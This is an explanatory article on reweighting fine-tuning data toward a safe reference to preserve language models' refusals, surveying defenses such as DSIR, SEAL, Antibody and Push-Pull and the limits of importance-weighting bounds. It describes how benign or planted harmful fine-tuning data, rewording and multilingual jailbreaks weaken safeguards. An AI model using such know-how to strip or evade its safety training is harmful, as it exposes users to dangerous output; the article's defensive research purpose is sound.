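# What reweighting fine-tuning data toward a safe reference distribution can guarantee

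## What is reweighting toward a safe reference, and what would a guarantee say?

Reweighting toward a safe reference is a way of preparing data for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished language model to a new task. The developer gives each training example a weight, chosen so that the weighted examples together resemble a small, curated set of safe ones. The developer hopes the model will learn the task and keep the safety behaviour it already had. Statisticians have studied this kind of weighting for decades under the name "importance weighting" and have proved many results about it. How much those results help with a language model's refusals depends on which of several different kinds of guarantee one wants.

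### What fine-tuning does, and what it can undo

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies n pairs, each with a prompt x and the answer y that the model ought to give. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to make those answers more probable. It does so by minimising the log loss:

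loss(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The loss on an example is zero if the model gives the supplied answer probability 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Developers often divide it by the answer's length in tokens to get an average loss per token. The loss doesn't measure safety, and if the data contain no harmful prompts, it has no term for how the model answers them.

The safety behaviour comes from earlier training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional method, which trains the model to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the intent that the prompt suggests. The result can be brittle. When OpenAI's refusal-trained model o3 received two requests for the same electrical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge, it answered the one in neutral technical language and refused the one that sounded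 more suspicious. OpenAI's later method scores the output instead. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so a seriously unsafe answer receives no reward, while a general, harmless answer to a delicate question can receive a high one.

Refusing and being harmless are therefore separate properties, and measurements of them can differ. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues scored the same fine-tuned models with two automated judges, one for compliance and the other for harmful content. Compliance scores were generally higher than harmfulness scores, because models often gave safe answers that were not refusals. In the smallest model, the two scores often moved in opposite directions during training.

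This line of work began in 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset not designed to be harmful (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. After one pass through the data, the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers scored 5, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

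Newer models show the same effect, but its size varies widely. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and benign dataset, using four open models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The refusal rate, averaged over seven benchmarks, fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Mathematics data lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while broad instruction data lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Code data left one model almost unchanged but reduced another's refusal rate from 0.781 to 0.136.

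Even a small amount of benign data can make a model less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had given almost no unsafe answers to harmful prompts, and the rate of unsafe answers rose as high as 85.7% after 100 benign examples. The data can also be mundane. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that models' average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits after fine-tuning on 5,000 real customer messages about bookings.

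This loss is not inevitable. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) cut unsafe answers from 15.96% to 4.62% by adjusting ordinary training settings such as the batch size and learning rate, counting an answer as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase. Fine-tuning on ORCA, one of their benign datasets, caused almost no unsafe answers. The measured harm also depends on the benchmark. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics and found it less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another. The composition of the data is therefore one of several causes of the damage, and a method that changes only the data leaves the other causes in place.

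### Weights, filters and mixtures

Call the distribution that the user's fine-tuning examples come from Q, and the distribution behind the safe reference P. The natural weight for an example is the density ratio, w = P/Q, which measures how much more likely the example is under the safe reference than under the user data. The weighted training loss is then

weighted loss(θ) = −(1/n) Σ wᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

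Suppose the user data are one third recipes, one third poems and one third refusals to help someone break into an email account, with one example of each. In the safe reference, two thirds of the examples are refusals of that kind. The table gives the resulting weights and invented losses for two candidate models.

| Example | Share in Q | Share in P | Weight w | Loss of Model 1 | Loss of Model 2 |
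|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Poem | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Refusal | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Without weights, Model 1 has an average loss of 1.2 and Model 2 an average loss of 1.3, so training favors Model 1, which is good at recipes and poems but bad at refusing. The weights change only how much each example's loss counts. With them, Model 1's average loss is (0.1 + 0.2 + 6.0)/3 = 2.1 and Model 2's is (0.45 + 0.6 + 3.6)/3 = 1.55, so training favors Model 2.

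Filtering is the extreme case of reweighting, in which some weights are exactly zero. Dropping the poem and weighting the other two examples equally would give Model 1 a loss of (0.2 + 3.0)/2 = 1.6. Developers often combine filtering with unequal weights. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) describes a method that computes a weight for every user example, keeps the 80% with the largest weights, and weights those examples unequally during training.

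Mixing differs from reweighting because it adds safety examples that the user never supplied. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, adding 500 safety examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. The difference affects what one could hope to prove, because if the three-example dataset had no refusal in it, no choice of weights could add one, whereas mixing could.

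### The identity behind the weights

In the toy case the weighted loss of Model 1 was 2.1. Computing its average loss directly under the safe reference gives the same number: 0.2 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/6 + 3.0 × 2/3 = 2.1. This holds in general. The average over Q of weight times loss is

Σ Q(x, y) · [P(x, y) / Q(x, y)] · loss(x, y) = Σ P(x, y) · loss(x, y)

and the right-hand side is the average loss over P. The Q in front cancels the Q in the denominator, and that is the whole proof. One can therefore measure performance on the safe reference distribution using only examples from the user data, provided that everything that can occur under P can also occur under Q. Otherwise the sum on the left misses part of P.

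The textbook version of the identity, derived in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024), uses weights that depend on the input alone, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). Cancelling Q(x) leaves P(x) multiplied by Q(y | x), the chance of each answer in the user data given the prompt. To get an average over P, we must assume that Q(y | x) equals P(y | x). Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the two distributions differ in which inputs occur but the relation between input and output stays the same.

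For chat data, the inputs are prompts and the outputs are replies, and the assumption can fail. Suppose the user data contain a harmful prompt followed by a helpful reply, and the reference contains the same prompt followed by a refusal. A weight based on the prompt alone would then make the helpful reply count for more. A weight based on both the prompt and the reply avoids this mistake but is harder to estimate.

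### Four things a guarantee could mean

The identity is exact, and it is tempting to read it as a promise that the fine-tuned model will be safe. Between the two lie at least four different claims:

- (a) The weighted loss estimates the loss on P well.
- (b) The trained model has low loss on P.
- (c) The trained model refuses harmful prompts drawn from P.
- (d) The trained model refuses harmful prompts chosen by anyone.

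Each needs more than the one before.

Claim (a) goes beyond the identity because the identity concerns averages over all of Q, and a developer has only a finite sample. Suppose the developer in the toy case has three random draws from Q. With probability (2/3)³, about 30%, none of them is the refusal, and the weighted loss of Model 1 comes out between 0.1 and 0.2, when its true loss on P is 2.1. If all three draws are the refusal, the estimate is 6.0. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out over many repetitions, but a developer with one dataset can still get an estimate that is far off. Kimura and Hino likewise describe the plain weighted method as unbiased but numerically unstable when the sample is small. A guarantee of type (a) has to state how many examples are enough for a given accuracy.

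Claim (b) concerns the model that training picks. Training picks a model because its weighted loss is low, which favours models whose loss the sample understates. In the unlucky 30% of cases above, Model 1 looks better than Model 2 and training selects it, although it is worse on P. The estimate therefore has to be good for all the candidate models at once, and the covariate-shift bound, the main theorem in this area, gives a guarantee of this kind. For the selected model to have a low loss on P, some candidate must also have a low loss on P, and training must find it. The toy example fails the first of these conditions, since even the better model, Model 2, has a loss of 1.55.

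In (c), the subject changes from loss to behaviour. First, (c) requires P to contain harmful prompts, which safe references do not always include. The Push-Pull method, for example, uses 50 verified examples from the user's own task as its safe reference. If that task is school mathematics, a low loss on P means only that the model answers school mathematics questions well.

Even when P is full of refusals, a low average loss per token can hide a high loss on the token that determines whether the model refuses. Suppose the model gives the first token of a 50-token refusal a probability of 0.4, and each later token a probability of 0.99 given the tokens before it. The average loss is below 0.03 per token, but if the remaining 0.6 for the first token belongs to an opening such as "Sure", a model that always outputs its most likely token will comply every time.

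There is evidence that real models fail in roughly this way. Guo and colleagues examined a model fine-tuned on benign data at the first position of its answers to harmful prompts. The internal refusal signal was still there, but the compliance signal had grown stronger. Supplying a fixed refusal-style opening cut unsafe answers by 50% without retraining, which suggests that much of the damage is in how an answer begins. A low loss does imply refusal if it is close enough to the lowest loss that any model could reach on those prompts, but someone has to check that this further condition holds.

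Claim (d) does not involve P. An average over P gives little information about rare prompts, and an attacker can look for those or for prompts that P does not contain. The two requests about the pyrotechnic charge show that this can take very little rewording. Switching languages may also work. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, models were fine-tuned on benign data in nine languages, and compliance with unsafe prompts rose as much as fourfold in some settings, depending on both the fine-tuning language and the test language. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* lists as a limitation that its reference sets are fixed while attacks keep changing, and gives multilingual jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training by switching language) as an example. A larger sample from P would not help, because the attacker's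 prompts are not drawn from P.

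## How are the weights computed in practice?

The weights in the toy case came from a table of known shares. A real developer has only n user examples and a usually much smaller set of m reference examples, and cannot look up how probable a given text is under P or Q. The developer can either try to estimate the density ratio from the two samples or choose weights by some other sign that an example is safe. Of the five methods below, only the oldest, DSIR, explicitly estimates a density ratio. This matters for any guarantee because the identity in the previous section holds for the density ratio and fails for most other weights.

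### DSIR: a ratio of word counts

DSIR is short for Data Selection with Importance Resampling. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, designed it for pretraining, the first stage of training on bulk text. It picks documents from a huge raw collection so that they resemble a target such as Wikipedia. Nothing in it is specific to safety, but a developer can use a safe reference as the target. Estimating P and Q for whole texts is usually intractable, so DSIR works with a crude summary of each text:

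1. List every word and every pair of adjacent words, and assign each to one of 10,000 buckets by a fixed rule. The summary is the number of items in each bucket.
2. Count how often each bucket occurs in the reference and in the raw data. This gives two sets of bucket probabilities, pⱼ and qⱼ.
3. Treat each text as a series of independent draws from the buckets. With zⱼ for the text's count in bucket j, the weight is then given by log w = Σ zⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ).
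4. Draw k texts without replacement, with chances proportional to w, and train on them with equal weights.

The procedure selected 100 million documents in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine. It computes a density ratio for the summaries, not for the texts themselves. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" differ in one word and two pairs of adjacent words, so in a long example the difference between complying and refusing affects three terms of a sum that may have hundreds.

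The sum also depends on the length of the text. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which reran DSIR on pretraining data, notes that the log-ratios are negative on average over the raw text, so longer documents tend to score lower. If the average is −0.05 per term, a text with 20 terms gets a weight of 0.37 and one with 200 terms gets 0.00005. Dividing the sum by the number of terms reduces this bias, but the result is no longer the log of a density ratio.

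The last step limits how far DSIR can shift the data. Xie and colleagues meant k to be a small fraction of the raw collection, but *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which used DSIR as a baseline for fine-tuning, kept 80% of the user data in its main experiments. Keeping 80% without repeats can raise the share of any kind of example by a factor of at most 1/0.8 = 1.25. In the toy case, even perfect weights could raise refusals from 33% of the data to at most 42%, while the reference has 67%.

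### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A developer can also estimate the ratio by training a classifier to guess which of the two sets an example came from. *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* (2024) sets out the standard recipe. Label the reference examples 1 and the user examples 0, and train a model to output c, the probability that the label is 1. By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier would output

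c = mP / (mP + nQ)

and rearranging this gives the weight:

w = P/Q = [c / (1 − c)] · (n/m)

In the toy case with equal sample sizes, a refusal has c = (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/3) = 2/3. The odds c/(1 − c) are 2, which is the weight in the table. Like the identity, the recipe requires Q to give nonzero probability to everything that has nonzero probability under P, which statisticians call the support condition.

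The factor n/m corrects for unequal sample sizes, but the correction may not be enough. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical experiments in which classifier-based ratios were severely biased when the samples differed in size or the distributions overlapped poorly. Both conditions are likely when comparing fine-tuning data with a safe reference.

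A classifier can use richer features than word counts, but this doesn't always help. Xie and colleagues tried two classifier-based versions of DSIR and tested the resulting models on eight text classification tasks. The models from both versions had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 83.2, compared with 83.8 for word counts. On several tasks, scores varied by more than this difference between repeated runs.

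### What fifty reference examples can support

The Push-Pull method from the previous section uses 5,000 user examples and 50 reference examples. It doesn't train a classifier, but if someone trained one on those two samples, n/m would be 100 and the output c would be about 1% for a typical example. Outputs of 1%, 2% and 3% would give weights of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.1. An error of one percentage point can therefore double a weight, though it would hardly change the classifier's accuracy.

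Neither better training nor more user data can remove this uncertainty, because much of it comes from the reference sample. For example, if 1% of the user data and 2% of P have some feature, its true weight is 2. A developer might know the user share exactly but have to estimate the share in P from 50 draws. With probability 36%, none of the draws have the feature, and the estimated weight is 0. With probability 37%, one does, and the estimate is correct. With probability 19%, two do, and the estimate is 4. In the remaining 8% of cases, it is 6 or more.

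Flexible classifiers can also overfit. A model's hidden state is the list of numbers it computes internally at each token, and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this list has 4,096 entries. With that many features, a linear classifier can usually separate 50 examples from 5,000 perfectly, even if they all come from the same distribution. Training then pushes c towards 0 for every user example, and all the weights collapse. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) works through a simple case with two bell curves on either side of zero. If the samples don't overlap, the classifier's estimates are far off, even though the true log-ratio is a straight line with a finite slope. The sample size needed to avoid this grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the curves. A penalty on large coefficients prevents the collapse, but the weights then depend on the penalty's strength,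 which is hard to choose well with only 50 examples.

The experiments in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) suggest a rough limit on how far apart P and Q can be before classifiers fail. Classifiers typically worked well when the average log-ratio under P was below about 20, but were often severely inaccurate when it was much larger. More data helped little, since error fell only linearly as sample size grew exponentially. Text can reach this limit quickly, because a log-ratio averaging 0.2 per token adds up to 20 over a 100-token answer.

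Sample size also limits how accurate any estimator can be. *Is Spectral Self-Supervised Learning a Minimax Optimal Method of Density Ratio Estimation?* (2026) gives n^(−2β/(2β+D)) as the rate at which the best achievable worst-case error shrinks with sample size n, for density ratios with smoothness β in D dimensions. With β = 2, halving the error takes about three times as much data when D = 2 and about 67 million times as much when D = 100.

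This makes DSIR's crude summary look more reasonable. The assumption of independent draws is false, but it reduces the problem to estimating 10,000 bucket probabilities by counting. A small reference still provides little data for these estimates. Fifty examples of 100 words each contain about 10,000 words and word pairs, or one per bucket on average.

Errors in the ratio carry over to the loss. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, split the difference between the true loss on P and the weighted loss into two parts. Writing ŵ for the estimated weight, they get

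loss on P − weighted loss = average over Q of (w − ŵ) · loss + sampling error

More user data reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the developer in the toy case estimates the refusal's weight as 1 instead of 2 and gets the other weights right. Model 1's weighted loss then approaches 1.1 instead of 2.1 as the number of user examples grows.

### What the theory assumes about large ratios

A density ratio can be very large. If one reference example in ten is a refusal, but only one user example in 10,000 is, refusals have a weight of 1,000. Much of the theory rules out such cases by assuming that the ratio never exceeds some fixed number. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025) tested a standard estimator on simulated data where this assumption fails. The estimator had a low success rate even with large samples, while a modified version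 did well whether or not the assumption held.

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reviews what recent work assumes instead of a bounded ratio. Theory for classifier-based estimates typically assumes that the true ratio follows a particular formula, such as an exponential one. Two other analyses allow unbounded ratios but require them to be smooth, either after capping or within every bounded region. A third works with the logarithm of the ratio and assumes that the ratio stays above some positive number. This last assumption is a poor fit for fine-tuning, because harmful user examples that never occur under the safe reference have a ratio of zero.

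Liu and colleagues' own method first compares P with a mixture of P and Q. The resulting "relative" ratio is

φ = w / (αw + 1 − α)

where α is the share of P in the mixture. It can never exceed 1/α, which makes it easier to estimate. They then cap the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary ratio. The conversion is delicate near the ceiling. With α = 1/2, a φ of 1.98 means a weight of 99, and a φ of 1.97 means a weight of only 66.

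Their guarantee needs two main assumptions. The average of wᵐ over the user data must be finite for some m above 2, and φ must be smooth in a sense defined by a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Given equally large samples of size n from P and Q, the error bound shrinks like n^(−s), with

s = ι/(2ι + 1) · (1 − 4/m)

where ι, at least 1/2, measures smoothness. An m of 3 satisfies the assumption, but the bound shrinks only if m is above 4.

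The theorem also requires a minimum sample size. For a standard Gaussian kernel and 95% confidence, the minimum is more than 6,700 examples from each distribution in the smoothest case and at least 1.2 million in the least smooth. The estimator may well work with fewer examples than the proof requires, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a reference set of 50 examples.

Capping the weights is a common way to make them more stable. *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) also proves a finite-sample bound for an estimator that keeps the log-ratio within a set range. However, an upper cap shrinks the weights of the examples that are common in the reference and rare in the user data, which are the refusals if the reference consists of refusals.

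### SEAL and the Bayesian Data Scheduler: weights from training losses

SEAL avoids the ratio altogether. Shen and colleagues look for weights such that a model trained on the weighted user data does well on safe data:

choose the weights to minimise the safe-data loss of θ*, where θ* is the model with the lowest weighted loss on the user data

This is a two-level problem, because every candidate set of weights needs its own training run. To avoid all those runs, Shen and colleagues update the weights and two copies of the model together:

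1. The first copy takes a training step on a safe example and a weighted user example.
2. The second copy takes a step on the weighted user example alone.
3. If the first copy has a higher loss on the user example than the second, the example's weight goes down. If it has a lower loss, the weight goes up.

The idea is that an example that conflicts with the safe data will be harder to fit for a model that is also learning the safe data. The developer uses the weights only to rank the examples, then keeps the top-ranked ones (80% in the main experiments) and fine-tunes the original model on them, weighting them equally.

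Two copies of a large model take a lot of memory, so most of the experiments used a version of the method without the second copy. This version assumes that the second copy's loss would be near zero on every user example. The weight then depends only on the first copy's loss, so a difficult but harmless example can look unsafe.

In the main experiments, the "safe" reference data were 112,000 examples from SlimOrca, a general instruction-following dataset, rather than a set of refusals. The user data combined 90,000 other SlimOrca examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe examples from a collection of attempts to get harmful answers from a model.

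SEAL's weights need not be density ratios. If the user data contain the same example twice, a density ratio gives both copies the same weight. But SEAL's objective depends only on the sum of the two weights, so weights of 2 and 0 are as good as 1 and 1.

In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian inference to derive a similar procedure, the Bayesian Data Scheduler. They give each user example an unknown "safety attribute", aᵢ, and infer a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the attributes and the model's parameters given both datasets. The reference consists of harmful prompts paired with safe answers, 1,000 by default, so it is much closer to the behaviour developers want to preserve.

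Hu and colleagues cannot compute the posterior directly, so they draw samples from it by taking gradient steps with added random noise. The attributes become weights through the softmax function, sᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ), which makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. Leaving out the noise and the prior, each step changes an attribute by an amount proportional to

sᵢ · (weighted average loss − lossᵢ)

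Examples with a below-average loss gain weight and the others lose it. With softmax weights, SEAL's lighter version follows the same rule.

The toy case shows how far this can be from a density ratio. With equal starting weights, Model 1 has an average loss of 1.2, so the recipe (0.2) and the poem (0.4) gain weight and the refusal (3.0) loses it. The density ratio instead gives the refusal a weight of 2 and the others 0.5 each. In the Bayesian Data Scheduler, the model also trains directly on the safe answers, which should lower its loss on refusals and so protect their weights. But this extra training is a form of mixing, so if the finished model refuses well, the weights may be only part of the reason. In SEAL, the final model never trains on the reference.

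Hu and colleagues also analyse when their procedure converges to samples from the posterior. They assume a link between high loss and unsafe examples, and the convergence result is not evidence for that link.

### Antibody: weights from the model's own preference for refusing

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, use the model that is being fine-tuned to weight its own training data. For each user prompt xᵢ, they compare the probability of the supplied answer yᵢ with that of a stock refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request":

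scoreᵢ = log [ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) / p_θ(refusal | xᵢ) ]

A softmax then turns the scores in each training batch, usually 16 examples, into weights. A safety-trained model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples should score low. If a benign example scores 4 and a harmful one scores 0, the benign one gets about 55 (e⁴) times as much weight at a softmax temperature of 1. The weights change throughout training because the current model scores each new batch.

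At this stage the model's existing behaviour takes the place of a reference dataset. The score contains a ratio of the probabilities of two answers under one model, whereas a density ratio compares the probability of one example under two distributions. This difference matters when the user data contain refusals. A stock refusal scores about 0 because it is compared with nearly the same text. A benign answer with a score of 4 would therefore outweigh it 55 to 1, while a density ratio toward a refusal-rich reference would give the refusal more weight.

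The scheme is also circular. If fine-tuning weakens the model's preference for refusing, harmful answers score higher and gain weight, which weakens the preference further. Nguyen and colleagues try to prevent this with a round of safety training before the user's data arrive. They shift the model's parameters in the direction that harmful data would push them, and train the model to keep preferring refusals after the shift. The weights therefore depend on this earlier training, for which the developer needs both refusals and harmful examples.

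### Safety Optimal Transport: weights from distances

Safety Optimal Transport is the full name of the Push-Pull method. It places every example at a point in space and chooses weights according to the distances between points. The procedure in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* is as follows:

1. Feed each prompt and its answer to the original safety-trained model, whose parameters stay frozen. Take the last layer's hidden state at the last token as the example's position.
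2. Set the cost of moving weight between two examples to their cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their hidden states.
3. Define the optimal transport distance, OT, between two weighted sets as the lowest total cost of rearranging the weight of one set to match the other.
4. Choose weights for the user data that minimise (1 − λ) · OT(user data, safe set) − λ · OT(user data, harmful set).
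5. Keep the 4,000 of 5,000 user examples with the largest weights, and fine-tune on them with a weighted loss.

The first term in step 4 pulls the user data towards the safe set, and the second pushes it away from the harmful set. The experiments used λ = 0.5, which gives the two terms equal influence. The harmful set had 5,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and the safe set had 50 clean examples of the user's own task.

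None of these steps estimates a density, and the optimal weights can be very different from a density ratio. Minimizing the pull term alone would move each reference example's share of the weight onto the nearest user example, leaving at most 50 of the 5,000 user examples with any weight. The actual method adds a term that spreads the transport more evenly, and the push term changes the solution further.

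The weights it finds in practice are mild. On a scale where the average is about 1, harmful user examples had a mean weight of 0.77 and safe ones 1.01. Weights like these would leave most of the harmful examples' influence in place, so most of the safety benefit must come from the cut to 4,000 examples.

The formula for the final training weights evens them out still more. It takes the exponential of each original weight and rescales the results. The original weights sum to 1 over 5,000 examples, so the average is 0.0002. An example with 50 times the average weight, or 0.01, ends up counting only about 1% more than an average example, since e^0.01 is 1.010 and e^0.0002 is 1.0002. If the code follows the formula, the last stage is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the selected examples.

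The push term can also give refusals low weights by mistake. One example in the user data paired a request for Taylor Swift's home address with a polite refusal. The push term alone gave this example a low weight, which the paper attributes to the example's surface resemblance to harmful data. The full method gave it a high weight, so the pull term corrected the mistake in this case.

Even so, the pull term draws the weighted data toward clean examples of the user's task, not toward examples of refusing. A perfect match would remove any planted harmful examples, which is a real benefit, but it would leave ordinary benign fine-tuning data, which can also weaken refusals. Such a match therefore does not directly show whether the fine-tuned model will still refuse.

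## What does the covariate-shift bound promise when its conditions hold?

If a developer has the exact density ratio for every user example, the weighted loss is right on average but can still be wrong on any one dataset, as it could be with three draws from the toy case. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved that the loss on P is at most the weighted loss plus a margin. The margin depends on the number of examples, how uneven the weights are, and the number of models that training can choose from.

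The theorems assume that the user examples are independent draws from Q, that P and Q differ only by covariate shift, and that the developer knows the weights. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a blog post that works through the proofs, treats the weights as given because estimating them is as hard as estimating a probability density. If the weights are for whole prompt-answer pairs, the theorems hold without the covariate-shift assumption.

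The loss must also lie between 0 and 1. Log loss has no upper limit, so the theorems don't cover it directly. A developer can instead apply them to a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training can still use log loss, since the theorems don't depend on how the developer found the model.

### The mean and variance of the weights

Two numbers describe the weights in these theorems: M, the largest weight, and d2, the average of w² over the user data. Both of the following averages are over Q:

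average of w = Σ Q · (P/Q) = Σ P = 1

average of w² = Σ Q · (P/Q)² = Σ P²/Q = d2

Variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The weights average 1 and their squares average d2, so their variance is d2 − 1. In the toy case, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 2, so d2 is (0.25 + 0.25 + 4)/3 = 1.5 and the variance is 0.5. If P and Q are the same, every weight is 1 and the variance is zero.

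### One model, fixed in advance

For a single model chosen before anyone looks at the data, the bound is

loss on P ≤ weighted loss + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 d2 log(1/δ)/n)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of user examples and log is the natural logarithm. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent quantities can differ from its expected value, given their largest size and their variance. Here each quantity is a weight times a loss. Because the loss is at most 1, the product is at most M and its variance is at most d2.

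An invented example, which isn't from the paper, gives a sense of scale. A developer has 5,000 user examples, of which 2% are refusals, and a reference that is half refusals. Refusals look alike in both datasets, and so do the other examples, so only the proportions differ. A refusal then has a weight of 0.50/0.02 = 25 and any other example a weight of 0.50/0.98 = 0.51. This gives

d2 = 0.02 × 25² + 0.98 × 0.51² = 12.5 + 0.26 = 12.76

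At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and log(1/δ) is about 3.0. The term with M is 0.010 and the term with d2 is 0.124, so the margin is about 0.13. If the fixed model has a weighted loss of 0.10, its loss on the reference distribution is at most 0.23. With no shift, M and d2 would both be 1 and the margin would be 0.035, so reweighting makes the margin nearly four times as wide. Cortes and colleagues also state a cruder bound that uses M but not d2, which would give a margin of 0.48.

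A loss of 0.23 is an average over both halves of the reference, so if all the errors fell on the refusals, the model would get nearly half of them wrong.

The margin is larger than necessary for a good model, because the d2 term allows for a model that is wrong everywhere. Cortes and colleagues give a sharper version of the bound, in which the variance shrinks with the model's loss. In the best case, this version replaces d2 with M times the loss on P. In the example, it guarantees a loss of at most 0.05 for a model whose weighted loss is zero, compared with 0.13 from the simpler version.

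The example is also optimistic because it assumes that refusals look alike in both datasets. Weights for full texts can vary far more. By the formula above, d2 is also the average of w over P, which is at least e raised to the average log-ratio. A log-ratio averaging 0.2 per token over 100-token answers therefore gives a d2 of at least e²⁰, or about 485 million. With 5,000 examples, the margin would then exceed 700 even for one fixed model.

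### How much better a bound could be

No proof can shrink the margin indefinitely. Cortes and colleagues show that, with at least some constant probability, the weighted loss of some candidate model differs from its loss on P by at least

√((d2 − 1)/(4n))

The result requires a finite M, a value of (d2 − 1)/M² that is at least 1/n, and a candidate model that is always wrong. In the example, the formula gives 0.024. But the constant probability in the proof is below 0.5%, so the theorem doesn't rule out a smaller error at 95% confidence.

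In the example, a direct calculation gives a much higher probability. The weighted loss of an always-wrong model is the average weight in the sample, which has an expected value of 1. A sample of 5,000 has 100 refusals on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, which gives the average weight a standard deviation of 0.048. The average weight therefore differs from 1 by at least 0.024 in about 62% of samples.

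Dividing the weights by their sum would remove this error, since an always-wrong model would then have a weighted loss of exactly 1. But normalised weights give a biased estimate. Cortes and colleagues prove that, if d2 is finite, the normalised and original weights are close in large samples.

### Choosing among many models

Fine-tuning picks its model using the same data, so the bound has to hold for every model that it could return. For a finite set H of candidates, containing |H| models, the bound becomes

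loss on P ≤ weighted loss + 2M(log|H| + log(1/δ))/(3n) + √(2 d2 (log|H| + log(1/δ))/n)

The new term, log|H|, comes from adding up the models' failure probabilities. If the bound fails for each model with probability δ/|H|, it fails for at least one with probability at most δ. Replacing δ with δ/|H| in the earlier formula turns log(1/δ) into log|H| + log(1/δ).

The margin depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so choosing among a moderate number widens it only slightly. The table compares the margin for the example at 95% confidence with the margin for the same 5,000 examples without shift.

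| Candidates | Margin with the example's weights | Margin with no shift |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | 0.13 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 fixed models | 0.26 | 0.064 |
| 1 million fixed models | 0.35 | 0.084 |
| All settings of 80 bits | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| All settings of 10 million 16-bit parameters | about 370,000 | about 15,000 |

Ten million 16-bit parameters take up 160 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 160 million possible models, and log|H| is about 111 million. The loss can't exceed 1, so a bound with a margin of 370,000 is vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible value of the loss. In this example, the margin would fall below 1 only with about 6 billion user examples.

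A trained model can perform well even when its bound is vacuous. The theorem covers every setting of the parameters, and some settings may get all 5,000 user examples right and almost everything else wrong. A bound that also holds for those settings can't be small. Ordinary training may never reach such a setting, but the theorem uses no information about how training picks one. Better weights wouldn't fix this, because the bound is vacuous even with no shift.

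### Weights without an upper limit

The formulas so far require a finite M. The blog post calls this condition so restrictive as to be useless, and gives the example of two bell curves of the same width whose centres are 0.05 standard deviations apart. The distributions are almost the same, but the weight grows without limit in one tail. These huge weights are very rare, and d2 is only 1.0025.

For such cases, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that needs only a finite d2:

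loss on P ≤ weighted loss + 2^(5/4) · √d2 · [(p log(2en/p) + log(4/δ))/n]^(3/8)

Here p is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible the set of models is. It is the largest number of examples that can each be given a loss threshold so that, for every possible pattern of losses above and below the thresholds, some model in the set produces that pattern.

Apart from a logarithmic factor, this margin shrinks like n^(−3/8), whereas the d2 term for bounded weights shrinks like n^(−1/2). Halving the margin therefore takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of 4 times. The slower rate comes partly from a simplification in the proof. According to the blog post, the proof replaces an awkward expression with the power 3/4, which turns an exponent of 1/2 into 3/8. Cortes and colleagues note that a more precise but less readable version converges faster.

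The bound is also weak at realistic sample sizes. With the example's d2 and 5,000 examples, the margin is 0.95 when p is 1 and more than 1 when p is 2. The VC dimension, which is closely related to p, grows at least as fast as the number of parameters in common neural network designs.

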